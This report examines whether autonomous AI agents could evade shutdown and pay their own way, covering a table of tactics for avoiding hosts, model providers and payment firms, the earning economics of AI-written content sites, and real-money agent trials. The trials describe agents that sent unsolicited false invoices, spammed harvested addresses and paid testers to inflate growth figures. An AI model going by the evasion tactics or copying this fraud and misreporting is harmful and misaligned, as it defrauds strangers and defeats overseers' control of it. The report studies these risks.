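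Cells also give up economies of scale. In reply to Greenblatt, Wijk roughly calculated whether scattered machines could run a very large model. Wijk assumed a model that takes up 10 terabytes and uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, spread over 20 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The servers would exchange about 32 kilobytes of data per token, so a connection of 1 gigabyte per second could support at most 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to 15,000 to be realistic. At that rate, each server would perform about 3.75 quadrillion operations a second, between a fifth and a quarter of its capacity. Wijk concluded that this would probably work, though a slower or less reliable connection could make it impractical.

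Those 160 chips would cost $160 an hour at Segerie's price, or about $1.4 million a year. At 15,000 tokens a second, they could serve 300 copies at 50 tokens a second each, for about 53 cents per copy per hour. But all 300 copies would depend on one set of machines, so a single raid could stop them all. If each cell of ten copies ran its own set, each copy would have to earn $16 an hour to pay for the chips. An agent that uses a very large model would therefore struggle to be both cheap to run and hard to eliminate. A small model that fits on one machine mostly avoids this trade-off.

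A cell could instead buy inference from an ordinary provider, but that brings back the risk that the provider will cut it off. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers such a cutoff and three other ways to shut down an agent that has copied itself to a server nobody supervises.

| Route to shutdown | When it works | How an agent might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company closes the server | The agent is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host | Use the dark web, or a network of machines that no one company runs |
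| The model's provider blocks its requests | Only a few models are good enough | Switch models, or split a suspicious job into innocent-looking requests |
| Financial companies cut off its money | It uses cards or other conventional payments | Move to new cryptocurrency tokens |
| Defenders exploit flaws in its software | The software is full of security holes, as most agent-built apps probably are | Install fixes as developers release them |

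All four require somebody to notice the agent. A quiet one looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. A commenter suggested that hosting companies could watch for programs that create servers and copy files to them, and that model providers could look for accounts that never seem to have a human user. The commenter admitted that plenty of legitimate software does these things too.

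Payments may leave a better trail. Another commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argued that cryptocurrency is traceable by design, that agents would find it very difficult to launder, and that a growing population of them would leave many records. The author's reply did not address payments. It covered only inference records, where an agent could try to blend into the trillions of tokens that providers process each day. But tracing a payment helps most when it leads to a company that can freeze the money or close an account, and Ngo and Wijk disagreed about how easily anyone could cut off sales of computing power.

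People also have to want to act, and Segerie doubted that they would, because most AI development is beneficial and rules against bad agents would burden the good ones. Another participant in the 2024 debate estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that humanity would respond very cautiously, for example by hunting down all autonomous AI systems. Large thefts would surely provoke a response, but agents that cost each victim $20 might not, even if there were many victims.

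An incomplete response could make things worse. The commenter who worked out the 100-copy strategy compared it to a course of antibiotics that kills most of the bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. On this view, defenders should not start a campaign against a group of agents unless they are fairly sure they can finish it. *Personality Self-Replicators* accepts this where agents are already varied and changing, but treats it as less of a concern when there are only a handful of agents that barely differ. The comparison also assumes that the survivors escaped because of something they can pass on. If they were only lucky, removing most of the group still helps.

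### Slowing AI down while agents are loose

Ngo's broadest argument was that a world able to pause AI development could also easily restrict independent agents. Restraining the leading companies would require international agreement and close control over chips, and governments with that much power could also use it against agents renting a few servers. Ngo compared worrying about ARA to worrying about North Korea's weapons while the United States and China raced to build something far more destructive than nuclear bombs. If the two countries had the will to end their race, they could also deal with North Korea.

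The comparison is less reassuring than Ngo intended, because a smaller problem can persist even after countries agree to solve it. The United States and China have both opposed North Korea's nuclear programme at times, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

Greenblatt thought Ngo was probably right about throttling ("maybe 60% likely") but considered the remaining risk too high. Governments can find and shut down an ordinary AI project because it needs human employees, but a group of capable agents could do its own research without them. If companies slowed down and the agents did not, the agents would have time to catch up, which would remove one of the main assumptions behind the compute disadvantage.

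Greenblatt guessed that having quite powerful AI systems operating outside human control might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. An even chance of success, for example, would fall to about 40 per cent. That would be a real harm even if the agents never attacked anyone. Greenblatt also worried that a full defence might require measures that organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled agents to take the available resources first, perhaps illegally.

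The kind of slowdown matters too. The 2026 sceptic on LessWrong made an exception for rules that stopped companies from deploying their best models, because defenders could then no longer use those models to protect computers against rogue agents. A pause on training new models would let defenders keep using the ones they had. But open-weight models already released would also stay in use, so governments would still have to find rogue agents even under a well-designed pause.

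Some sceptics think that a few weak agents at large could help, because they would show the public what misaligned AI looks like and give defenders practice before anything worse appeared. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* even suggested that early defences should not be too good. Another participant objected that a warning loses its force if people could have prevented the harm and chose not to. Small frauds might also fail as a warning, because people may get used to them, as they did to spam.

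### How far the sides agree

Wijk, who gave the main reply on shutdown, claimed only that agents of about human ability might be difficult to eliminate completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Wijk explicitly declined to defend stronger claims. Wijk did not expect rogue agents to obtain 5 per cent or more of the world's AI chips, or as many as a well-funded legitimate company. Wijk also did not think that the skills needed for ARA would be enough for a takeover or significant damage, or that researchers should focus on a disaster caused by fairly dumb agents copying themselves.

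Wijk also thought tests of these skills could be useful. If they showed that a model clearly could not run the security operation needed to avoid shutdown, its developer would have a fairly strong argument that the model was not a threat outside the company. Greenblatt pointed out that it could still do damage inside the company, where it might have wide access and few controls, and Wijk agreed.

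Segerie also conceded that it was "a bit too much" to call the world "screwed" without a treaty, after Ngo objected that this was far too strong for a problem that might become serious at some indefinite time. The original post's argument had also relied on natural selection making agents more capable and more dangerous. Segerie later accepted Ngo's point that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, and said that the main force would be people in the open-source community who made agents cheaper and easier to run. The risk would then depend more on what people choose to build. But Segerie still thought that agents nobody could stop might mark a point of no return.

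The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a small population of agents that nobody can quite eliminate would be a nuisance or the start of something worse. Ngo thought it would matter less and less as the leading companies pulled ahead. Greenblatt thought the danger was that it would still be there when governments needed those companies to stop.

Views on timing narrowed similarly in the 2026 discussion. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* had earlier feared that OpenClaw-like agents could spiral out of control within weeks or months. They now thought this was probably wrong because the agents were not yet autonomous enough, though they did not think the remaining gap was wide. The author replied with the estimate of below 20 per cent for serious harm in 2026, which excludes scams that people had started themselves. Another commenter gave even odds that self-replicating agents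 of this kind would appear by the end of the year.

These estimates are compatible because agents can appear without doing much harm. But the author was counting on the few companies with capable models to block dangerous agents, and better open-weight models have since weakened that protection. The author expected the estimate to keep changing, and the weaker protection is a good reason to raise the figure for 2027.

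## Can published web content pay an agent's costs?

An agent's growth becomes a concern only once the agent can cover its costs. Web publishing is a natural place to start because a language model can write text and put it online without dealing with customers, and Qu and colleagues cite actual earnings from it. Writing now costs so little that the dispute is mostly about how many readers will come and how much each visit is worth.

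### How a site earns money

| Income | What triggers a payment | Who pays the site |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A visitor loads a page that carries ads, or clicks on one | An advertising network such as Google's AdSense, which collects from advertisers |
| Affiliate commission | A reader follows a tagged link and buys something | The seller, often through an affiliate network |
| Subscriptions and donations | A reader signs up | The reader, through a platform such as Substack or Patreon |
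| Digital goods | A customer buys a template, design or e-book | The customer, by card, through a marketplace or with cryptocurrency |
| Paid links | Another site's owner wants to rank higher in search results | That owner, usually through a broker |

Advertising is the easiest source of income to start with because the reader doesn't have to buy anything, whereas affiliate income requires a sale. If one visitor in 1,000 bought something and the commission was $5, the site would earn $5 per 1,000 visitors. Lakhani reports that Kraft, a site owner, considers affiliate links a good way to make money from an audience but a poor way to build one.

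He and Govindan (2026) conclude in *DeGenTWeb* that AI-written sites tend to make their money from one-off visits. They compared about 10,000 sites written mostly by language models with about 14,000 other sites. Only 3.1 per cent of the AI-written sites had subscription or donation links, against 8.6 per cent of the others, so few seem to rely on subscriptions from returning readers. The AI-written sites were also more likely to use AdSense (16.9 per cent against 12.1 per cent) and less likely to use the advertising companies that accept only high-quality sites.

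### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs an article site with advertising and publishes ten articles a day, or 300 a month. Each article uses 10,000 output tokens, perhaps 1,300 for the finished text and the rest for planning, checking and discarded drafts.

Live in the Future, a technology site, gives early-2026 prices of $14 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $0.40 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. An article of 10,000 output tokens therefore costs 14 cents with GPT-5.2 and 0.4 cents with GPT-5 nano, and 300 articles a month cost $42 or $1.20. A developer who built a site of AI-written product lists reported on longform.social paying $5 a month for hosting and $20 for the domain name. If the $20 covers a year, hosting and the domain name together cost $6.67 a month, which brings the monthly total with GPT-5.2 to $48.67.

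Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, work out what a publisher might earn from page views at 2025 advertising prices. Their low estimate is:

5.22 ads per page × 75% of ad slots filled × 70% kept by the publisher × $3.28 per thousand ads ≈ $8.99 per thousand page views

The site then breaks even at about 5,400 page views a month ($48.67 ÷ $8.99 × 1,000), which is 180 a day or 18 for each new article. With GPT-5 nano, it breaks even at about 875 a month.

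The estimate of $8.99 per thousand views is high for a new site, so these targets are harder to reach than they look. It assumes 5.22 ads per page, a figure taken from mainstream news pages, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer the calculation only as an illustration. With one ad per page and the same other assumptions, the site would earn $1.72 per thousand views and need about 28,000 views a month. Their high estimate, $30.81, uses the prices advertisers pay in private marketplaces, which a new site would struggle to join.

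The next table starts from a site with 10,000 views a month and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Monthly income | Monthly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 10,000 views, $8.99 per thousand, GPT-5.2 | $90 | $49 | +$41 |
| Traffic falls to 1,000 views | $9 | $49 | −$40 |
| Traffic rises to 100,000 views | $899 | $49 | +$850 |
| Income falls to $1.72 per thousand views | $17 | $49 | −$31 |
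| Income rises to $30.81 per thousand views | $308 | $49 | +$259 |
| The agent switches to GPT-5 nano | $90 | $8 | +$82 |

Traffic matters most, because income is proportional to both traffic and income per view, and traffic varies far more between sites. A cheaper model can save at most the $42 that the site spends on tokens. That is enough for a site with a modest readership to cover its costs, but not for one with almost no readers.

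AgentForge, a business site that an AI agent runs, reported 56 blog posts, about 13 visits a day and no income after two days. If each visitor viewed one page, that traffic would bring in about $3.50 a month at $8.99 per thousand page views, which would not pay for the hosting in the example even if the model were free. Two days is far too short to judge the site, but most new sites start with very few readers.

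AgentForge also reported costs of about $10 a day, roughly six times those of the example. Besides writing, an agent that runs a business has to choose subjects, read its traffic figures, fix errors and decide what to try next. To cover $300 a month from advertising, AgentForge would need about 33,000 views a month, 86 times its early traffic. At the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues quote for MiniMax M2.5, an agent running nonstop would need about 80,000 views a month to pay for inference alone.

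### The claim of 2,000 posts and $200

Luis Benavides, who built the blog agent that Qu and colleagues cite, reported on LinkedIn in 2025 that it had earned $200 from more than 2,000 posts, or at most ten cents per post. At $8.99 per thousand views, earning $200 would take about 22,000 views, or about 11 per post, which is plausible for a blog with some readers.

Whether it made a profit depends on the cost of each post. At 10,000 tokens per post and the prices above, using GPT-5.2 would have cost $280, for a loss of $80, while using GPT-5 nano would have cost $8, for a profit of $192. GPT-5.2, at $14 per million tokens, would have broken even at about 7,100 tokens per post, since each post earned ten cents. Neither model existed when Benavides wrote, so these figures only illustrate how much profit depends on the choice of model.

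The claim also leaves it unclear whether the agent wrote all 2,000 posts during the week in which it earned the $200. If it had been writing for months, the week's income depended on months of earlier work and spending. It's also unclear whether the income continued. A steady $200 a week would be $10,400 a year, but if traffic faded after seven days, the posts might never have earned more than the $200.

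The largest unknown is how much humans helped. Someone had to open the account that received the money, and Benavides may have chosen the subjects, fixed failures or brought readers he already had. Qu and colleagues describe the income as "platform-mediated", so a platform paid it under rules it could change. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit prohibit users from making money from AI-generated content, and that Medium does not accept appeals.

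The claim is therefore decent evidence that AI-written posts can bring in some money, but very weak evidence that they can cover an agent's costs.

### What content farms earn

People already run content farms, the business in the worked example, on a large scale. A content farm is a site or group of sites that publishes huge amounts of cheaply produced material to attract visitors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has identified 3,006 AI content farms and reports that the number is growing by 300 to 500 a month. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found 8,300 AI-generated sites in France, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

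In an early-2026 sample of the wider web, He and Govindan classified 20.9 per cent of sites as mostly AI-written, up from 2.0 per cent in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound because their detector misses text from many newer models. Fortune (2026) reported that a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 web pages found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of them.

Low model prices explain why these sites publish so much. An article costs 0.4 cents to write with GPT-5 nano, and a single page view earns 0.9 cents at $8.99 per thousand views. One view more than covers the cost of the article, so the owner has little reason to stop at 300 articles a month. The largest group of sites that He and Govindan traced to one owner had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home decoration, with more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author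 with an AI-generated portrait. At 10,000 tokens a post, writing 290,000 posts would cost about $1,160 with GPT-5 nano and $40,600 with GPT-5.2.

Information on what the owners earn is much harder to find. Many of the French sites target Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles on phones. Manach called it "a cash machine" that lets owners hope for thousands of dollars a day. Press Gazette reported that Discover had featured more than 75 AI-generated news sites in France and that 15 of them had reached its top 50 news sites, several for months in a row. Sites at that level probably earn far more than an agent needs.

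Video can pay even better. *This 22-year-old college dropout* (Roytburg, 2025) profiles Adavia Davis, who earns about $700,000 a year from AI-generated videos while working about two hours a day. But a person still decides what to make, and Davis had been building the business since 2020. The example may also be unusual, because journalists rarely profile the owners of unsuccessful channels.

Some farms manipulate readers or sell links instead of relying on honest advertising. Tom's Guide's *The internet is dying* describes AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites whose hidden prompts told a model to manipulate readers' emotions for profit. He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical sites that carried no ads but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that site owners pay to improve their search rankings. Such a site needs hardly any human readers, so an agent could run one without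 solving the traffic problem, but its income would depend on search engines failing to detect the paid links.

People also make money by selling the farms themselves. A reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63, partly to a freelancer on the marketplace Fiverr, for a site that published dozens of AI-written articles within a week, and found an industry of middlemen offering similar services. If these sites reliably made large profits, the sellers would have good reason to keep them.

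### Search rules and payment checks

Google's rules forbid "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to win search traffic instead of to help readers. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote them. Google applied it to the local news section of a site called National Today, according to *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished* (Bernstein, 2026). The section was removed from Google's search index within days after it was publicly exposed, and ChatGPT soon cited it much less too.

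Smaller sites can also lose their traffic suddenly. The developer on longform.social had been adding two to five pages a day, then published more than 600 at once to go with affiliate links for about 70 products. Three days later, the site's impressions (appearances in Google's search results) fell from more than 10,000 a day to between 50 and 60. The developer blames the mass upload, and the timing supports this. If 2 per cent of impressions led to a visit, visits would have fallen from about 6,000 a month, just above break-even in the worked example, to about 33.

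A site can also fail without a penalty. After running an automated blog for six months, the owner of adityakarnam.pages.dev found that Google listed the AI-written posts but almost nobody clicked on them. One had 452 impressions, which would bring four or five readers at a click rate of 1 per cent. The posts the owner wrote did better with readers because they answered narrow technical questions from first-hand experience.

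Enforcement is far from complete. In 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, He and Govindan found at least one mostly AI-written site among the first ten results 43.8 per cent of the time. Such sites ranked only slightly lower than others. The researchers' detector missed every site they generated with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new AI-written pages they gave it, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for their own.

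An owner who loses one site can also start another. Manach told Press Gazette that most of the French spammers buy expired domains, which may keep some of the previous site's reputation. An agent could do the same. A short-lived site may still be worth building if it costs $40 and earns $100 before Google removes it. Each site is a gamble, though, so the agent needs enough savings to survive several failures in a row.

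Collecting the money is also difficult, because AdSense pays a named person or company, who has to supply tax details and usually confirm a postal address. An agent has no legal identity, so it needs an owner's account, a company someone has set up, or a false identity. AdSense also withholds payment until the balance reaches a threshold, which is $100 in the United States. An agent whose site earns $17 a month would wait six months for its first payment and spend $292 in that time.

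Sites that use the same AdSense account share one payee, which is how He and Govindan found the 18 sites with a common owner. Google could cut off the advertising income of all 18 by closing that account. Selling digital goods for a stablecoin would avoid both the identity check and the risk that Google closes the account, but the agent would have to persuade readers to buy something and to pay in a way most never use.

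### Answers without clicks

Since 2024 Google has shown AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers placed above the ordinary search results. A reader satisfied with the answer has no need to visit the sites it cites, and a page that carries ads earns nothing from a reader who doesn't visit. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 61,212 links that Google cited in these answers and found visible ads on just over half of the pages.

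Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated the loss by comparing search traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, because Google introduced the feature in the United States well before Europe. Traffic to the English versions fell by about 5 per cent relative to the others. It fell by about 17 per cent relative to the Japanese versions, over a shorter period. Both figures include many searches for which Google showed no AI answer, so the effect when an answer does appear should be larger.

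A 5 per cent loss would cost the site in the worked example about $4.50 a month. That is minor compared with a search penalty, but Wikipedia may be a poor guide to an agent's site. Wikipedia is famous enough that some readers will look for it by name, while generic how-to articles are the easiest for an AI answer to replace. The Wikipedia data also stop at the end of 2024.

Publishers could instead charge AI companies for their crawlers' access to content. Cloudflare and Amazon both run systems for this, according to *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026). The paper argues against pricing by the page, because an AI answer uses separate facts, and proposes paying for smaller pieces of news content. That could reward original reporting, but it would not help most content farms, since an AI company has little reason to pay for a rewritten article when it can get the facts elsewhere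 and write the article itself.

### Why anyone else can do it too

Even if a site makes a profit today, other people can copy it. When nothing stops newcomers, which economists call free entry, they keep arriving until the last one barely covers its costs.

Suppose a subject such as houseplant care attracts 100,000 page views a month, worth $899 at $8.99 per thousand. A single site with GPT-5.2's costs would make a profit of $850 a month. That profit encourages copying, and the subject can support 18 sites before another would lose money. If the 18 sites share the traffic equally, each gets about 5,600 views and makes a profit of $1.27 a month.

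France may already be close to this point. Manach said its market was "so overcrowded" that some owners had begun to target other countries. A self-funding agent also has to compete with many owners who don't need to make a profit. A study by He and Govindan found no sign of a financial motive on 13.8 per cent of the mostly AI-written publishing sites in its general sample, and many of these looked like hobby projects or abandoned ones.

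An agent that exactly breaks even can keep running, so free entry alone doesn't make survival impossible. The greater problem is that the agent's costs are probably higher than its competitors'. A person with a simple script can run the $49 site and do the planning unpaid, whereas an agent like AgentForge spends $300 a month because it also has to manage itself. If scripts have pushed income per site down to $50, the agent loses $250 a month. Spreading its costs over many sites helps only if each site earns more than it costs to run, and competition removes that surplus.

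An agent could escape this competition by noticing a new subject within minutes, publishing before anyone else, and moving on when rivals copy it. It could also have something rivals lack, such as original data or loyal readers. But any advantage that comes from the agent's model will not last long if anyone can rent the same model.

### Falling model prices

The best argument that published content could pay an agent's costs is that AI keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

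How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and seven- to tenfold a year on puzzles based on games. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

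A 13-fold fall in token prices would cut the site's token bill from $42 to $3.23 a month and its break-even traffic from 5,400 to 1,100 views a month. A second year at that rate would save only about $3 more a month, leaving hosting and the domain as nearly all the cost. An agent with a larger inference bill would save more. If AgentForge's $300 all went on inference, the same work would cost $23 after a year, and about 86 page views a day would cover it.

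Benchmark prices may overstate the savings on real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finishing an open-ended job also involves retries, checks and often a person's approval, and expected the cost per completed task to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the price decline came from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors stopped covering any such losses, prices could rise for every agent that rents its model.

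The larger difficulty is that competitors get the cheaper model too. In the houseplant example, if costs fell to $9.90 a month, 90 sites could cover their costs instead of 18. Each would get about 1,100 views a month, earn $9.99 and make a profit of nine cents. Readers might gain if the articles improved, but the typical site would be no better off.

An agent would still benefit, because its management costs would fall along with its writing costs. The gap between AgentForge's $300 and a simple script's $49 would narrow to roughly $13, which the agent might cover by choosing slightly better subjects. Cheaper models could make a self-funding publisher more viable even while profits stayed near zero. But they would also make it cheaper for readers to ask a model about their houseplants directly, and the site would then start to lose its 100,000 page views.

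## What agents earned when given real money

All 15 businesses lost money in the most recent test with real money, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which ended in December 2026. Andon Labs, which puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses, asked three leading models to come up with their own business ideas and make as much profit as they could. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

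### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start sub-agents. The businesses had to give easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot. They could not contact people who had not asked to hear from them.

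| Model | Sales | Income | Spending | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | −$256 |

The spending column adds each model's income to its published loss. Together the models spent about $3,568 to bring in $826.

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". This strategy makes sense in a contest that doesn't charge for inference, but a self-funding agent has to pay for its model and server, so if it sold nothing it would still run out of money, though more slowly.

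People did buy from Fable, and two of its businesses brought in 94 per cent of its income. Rescheck Desk, which sold builders the energy-code reports they need for permits, spent about $450 to earn $316. Same Day Funeral Programs spent about $841 to earn $338. Both sold something that customers would pay for at short notice, but they spent too much to find each customer.

The published loss of $2,742 also excludes the cost of inference, which Andon Labs has not disclosed. In a similar 72-hour trial by Bottleneck Labs, inference cost about $400 per agent. If each of the 15 businesses used that much, inference would have cost $6,000, more than twice the published loss. The models and set-ups differed, so the actual cost could be much higher or lower, but it is probably too large to ignore.

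The ban on cold outreach probably did not reduce the models' income much, since Bottleneck Labs' agents sent thousands of emails and sold nothing. But it did rule out an almost free way for an unknown seller to reach strangers, which an agent with no owner to answer to could still use. These businesses had to pay to reach customers, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads.

It is less clear how much human help the businesses had. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra asked for it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks the other models sent to a human. Each business started with a working bank account, so the trial did not test whether an agent could open one.

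### Spam, false invoices and bought users

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents more freedom in a trial it reported in September 2026. Seven models each had $300 in a bank account, an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, a Stripe account and browsing tools meant to get past CAPTCHAs. The lab prompted them to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, their combined $2,100 had fallen to $1,740, and they had also used about $2,800 of inference. The only payment any agent received was $5 that the Grok 4.5 agent paid itself.

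The agents sent 2,797 emails but attracted only 11 real visitors to their sites. Even if 4 per cent of visitors bought something, which Faisal gives as a typical rate for ads run by people, the chance of at least one sale from 11 visitors would be only about 36 per cent (1 − 0.96^11). So few people saw the agents' products that the trial is weak evidence about their quality. Almost every agent also spent most of the three days in pauses it had chosen itself. Muse, Meta's model, paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

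The $12,431 in false invoices came almost entirely from the agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It had built CodeProbe, a service that checks public software projects for problems, and it emailed free reports to the projects' owners. When its email provider limited its messages, it paid for a second provider and sent another 113 emails before that company blocked it. It then noticed that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, which would get around the limits. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". The Grok agent found the same workaround and sent another $81 of invoices.

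Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. The 50 invoices averaged $247, so two payments of that size would have covered the $400 of inference that the average agent in the trial used. This somewhat supports the worry that agents will drift towards fraud if they pursue whatever earns money, since nothing else the seven agents tried came as close to making money. But fraud at this volume also drew complaints within days, and Stripe or the recipients' banks could have reversed the payments.

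The Grok agent's main business was ApplyBoost, which rewrote CVs. The agent collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and offered these people a free CV check and a paid rewrite. One complained publicly of hearing from ApplyBoost about three times a day.

An earlier trial by the same company tested whether an agent would do better with an existing business. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. Saul had $350, a Mac mini and 24 hours to grow the business. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447. Only $99.50 of that came out of Saul's accounts, so the rest presumably went on inference.

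Saul could improve the app's code but had trouble promoting it. Bot checks kept it from posting on Reddit and on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. It emailed existing users repeatedly. It also wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and got permission to mention the app on the group's forum. When a bot check blocked that post too, Saul persuaded Roberts to post for it.

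With time running out, Saul spent the $99.50 on 50 paid testers and set up the job to give them a reason to buy the app. Their purchases would have counted as growth, even though each sale lost money. Saul changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. Some of its difficulties were not its fault. The bank's system for issuing card details was broken, which Bottleneck Labs had not noticed, and Saul lost three hours to a browser that had used up the computer's memory. A day is also far too short to turn around an app with 61 users. The dishonesty is harder to blame on bad luck, because the same model had a working way to tell its owner that it had failed.

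### Agents with more time

Some individuals have given their agents much longer to earn money. An applicant on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects, set up an agent in August 2026 with a server and 21.5 USDC (a stablecoin worth a dollar) and told it to pay for itself. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned $1.11.

The applicant estimates that the server costs about $10 a day and writes that the agent fell short by a factor of about 125, but these figures are inconsistent. At $10 a day, a 30-day month costs $300, about 270 times the agent's income. A factor of 125 would mean a server costing less than $5 a day. The agent is far from breaking even on either figure. It kept running only because its owner paid for the server, since the money in its own wallet would have covered about two days.

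The agent's work seems to have been decent. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are rewards people offer for a stated task. None was rejected, and two took first place, one of them against 128 people. All of its income came from bounties and averaged about two cents per submission, so either the rewards were tiny or most of the accepted work paid nothing. It also listed 12 tools for sale on Apify, a marketplace for web software, but nobody used them.

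A blog in the voice of an AI agent called Sami gives a similar account over a longer period, although nobody else has confirmed it. According to samiopenlife's post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent spent $30 a day on inference and earned $50 from a single contract, for a bot it built in the second week. It then turned to selling a $5 collection of essays, and would have to sell six copies a day, ignoring fees, to cover its inference.

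Lengths and group sizes vary so much between these trials that daily figures are easier to compare.

| Trial | Income per agent per day | Known cost per agent per day | Does the cost include inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs, 15 businesses | $17 | $74 | No |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $0 | $150 | Yes |
| Bottleneck Labs, one existing app | $0 | $447 | Presumably |
| Manifund applicant's agent | $0.04 | $10 | Unclear |
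| samiopenlife | $0.63 | $30 | Yes |

An income of $17 a day would have more than covered the Manifund applicant's server, but Andon Labs' businesses had to spend $74 a day to earn it, mostly on acquiring customers. The agents that were cheap to run had no such budget and earned almost nothing.

### How much agents buy from each other

An agent might avoid the cost of human customers by selling to other agents, which can find a service in a directory and pay for it within seconds. The Manifund applicant tried to measure this market using the registry of x402, a protocol for paying in stablecoin during a web request. On 21 August 2026, the registry had 15,155 listings, which had earned a total of about $32,000 in 30 days. One service that sells gift cards earned 68 per cent of that, and the median listing earned two cents a month.

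Without the gift cards, the whole registry took in about $10,200 a month. That would cover the $300 monthly cost of 34 agents like the applicant's, if they received every payment and had no other expenses. An agent that relied on listings that earned the median income would need 15,000 of them, nearly the entire registry.

The count covers listings and payments, although the applicant calls it counting the buyers. A thousand payments could come from a thousand customers or from one developer testing a service. The registry may also omit x402 services that never joined it. Even so, the market would have to be many times larger than the count suggests to support a sizeable population of agents. Ten days later, the registry had shrunk to 14,441 listings. OpenTask, a separate marketplace, had 290 agents offering services and had never recorded a contract.

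Sellers may have arrived first because listing a service costs almost nothing. Owners could later let their agents buy more, and the market would then grow quickly. For now, though, an agent that sells to other agents depends on the budgets of those agents' owners, so the money still comes from people.

### Better results where customers are guaranteed

Agents have done much better in businesses that come with customers. The best-known example is Project Vend, in which an AI agent ran a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office from 2025. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, which installed it, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a little boring, and that after a year a human could probably not do much better. His company sells the technology, so he is not neutral, but his judgement is plausible because the customers worked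 in the building and walked past the machine every day.

Two of Andon Labs' other real businesses, which lacked that advantage or had less friendly customers, did badly. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running another of its vending machines to give away all the stock, which bankrupted the business. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account of a shop in the city run by an Andon Labs agent. The shop had no customers during the visit and was losing money fast.

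Agents are even more likely to find customers in simulations. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Saul, finished with an average of 1.43 million yuan over five runs, 14 times its starting balance. Fifteen of the 18 models ended with more money than they started with, on average.

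The difference comes largely from how the simulated shop gets its sales. A formula takes the normal daily demand for each kind of product and multiplies it by factors for price, weekends, promotions, season, events and the shop's reputation. It then lowers the result if the agent has filled the shop with similar products. A shop with the worst possible reputation still gets 15 per cent of the demand a top-rated shop would get. A real website can get no visitors at all, even if it sells excellent products at fair prices.

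Fan and colleagues don't charge the agents for inference either, but that matters much less here than in the real trials. GPT-5.6 Sol made a profit of about 363 yuan, or roughly $50, each time it used a tool. The inference for each use would normally cost far less, so the business would have stayed profitable if the agent had paid for it.

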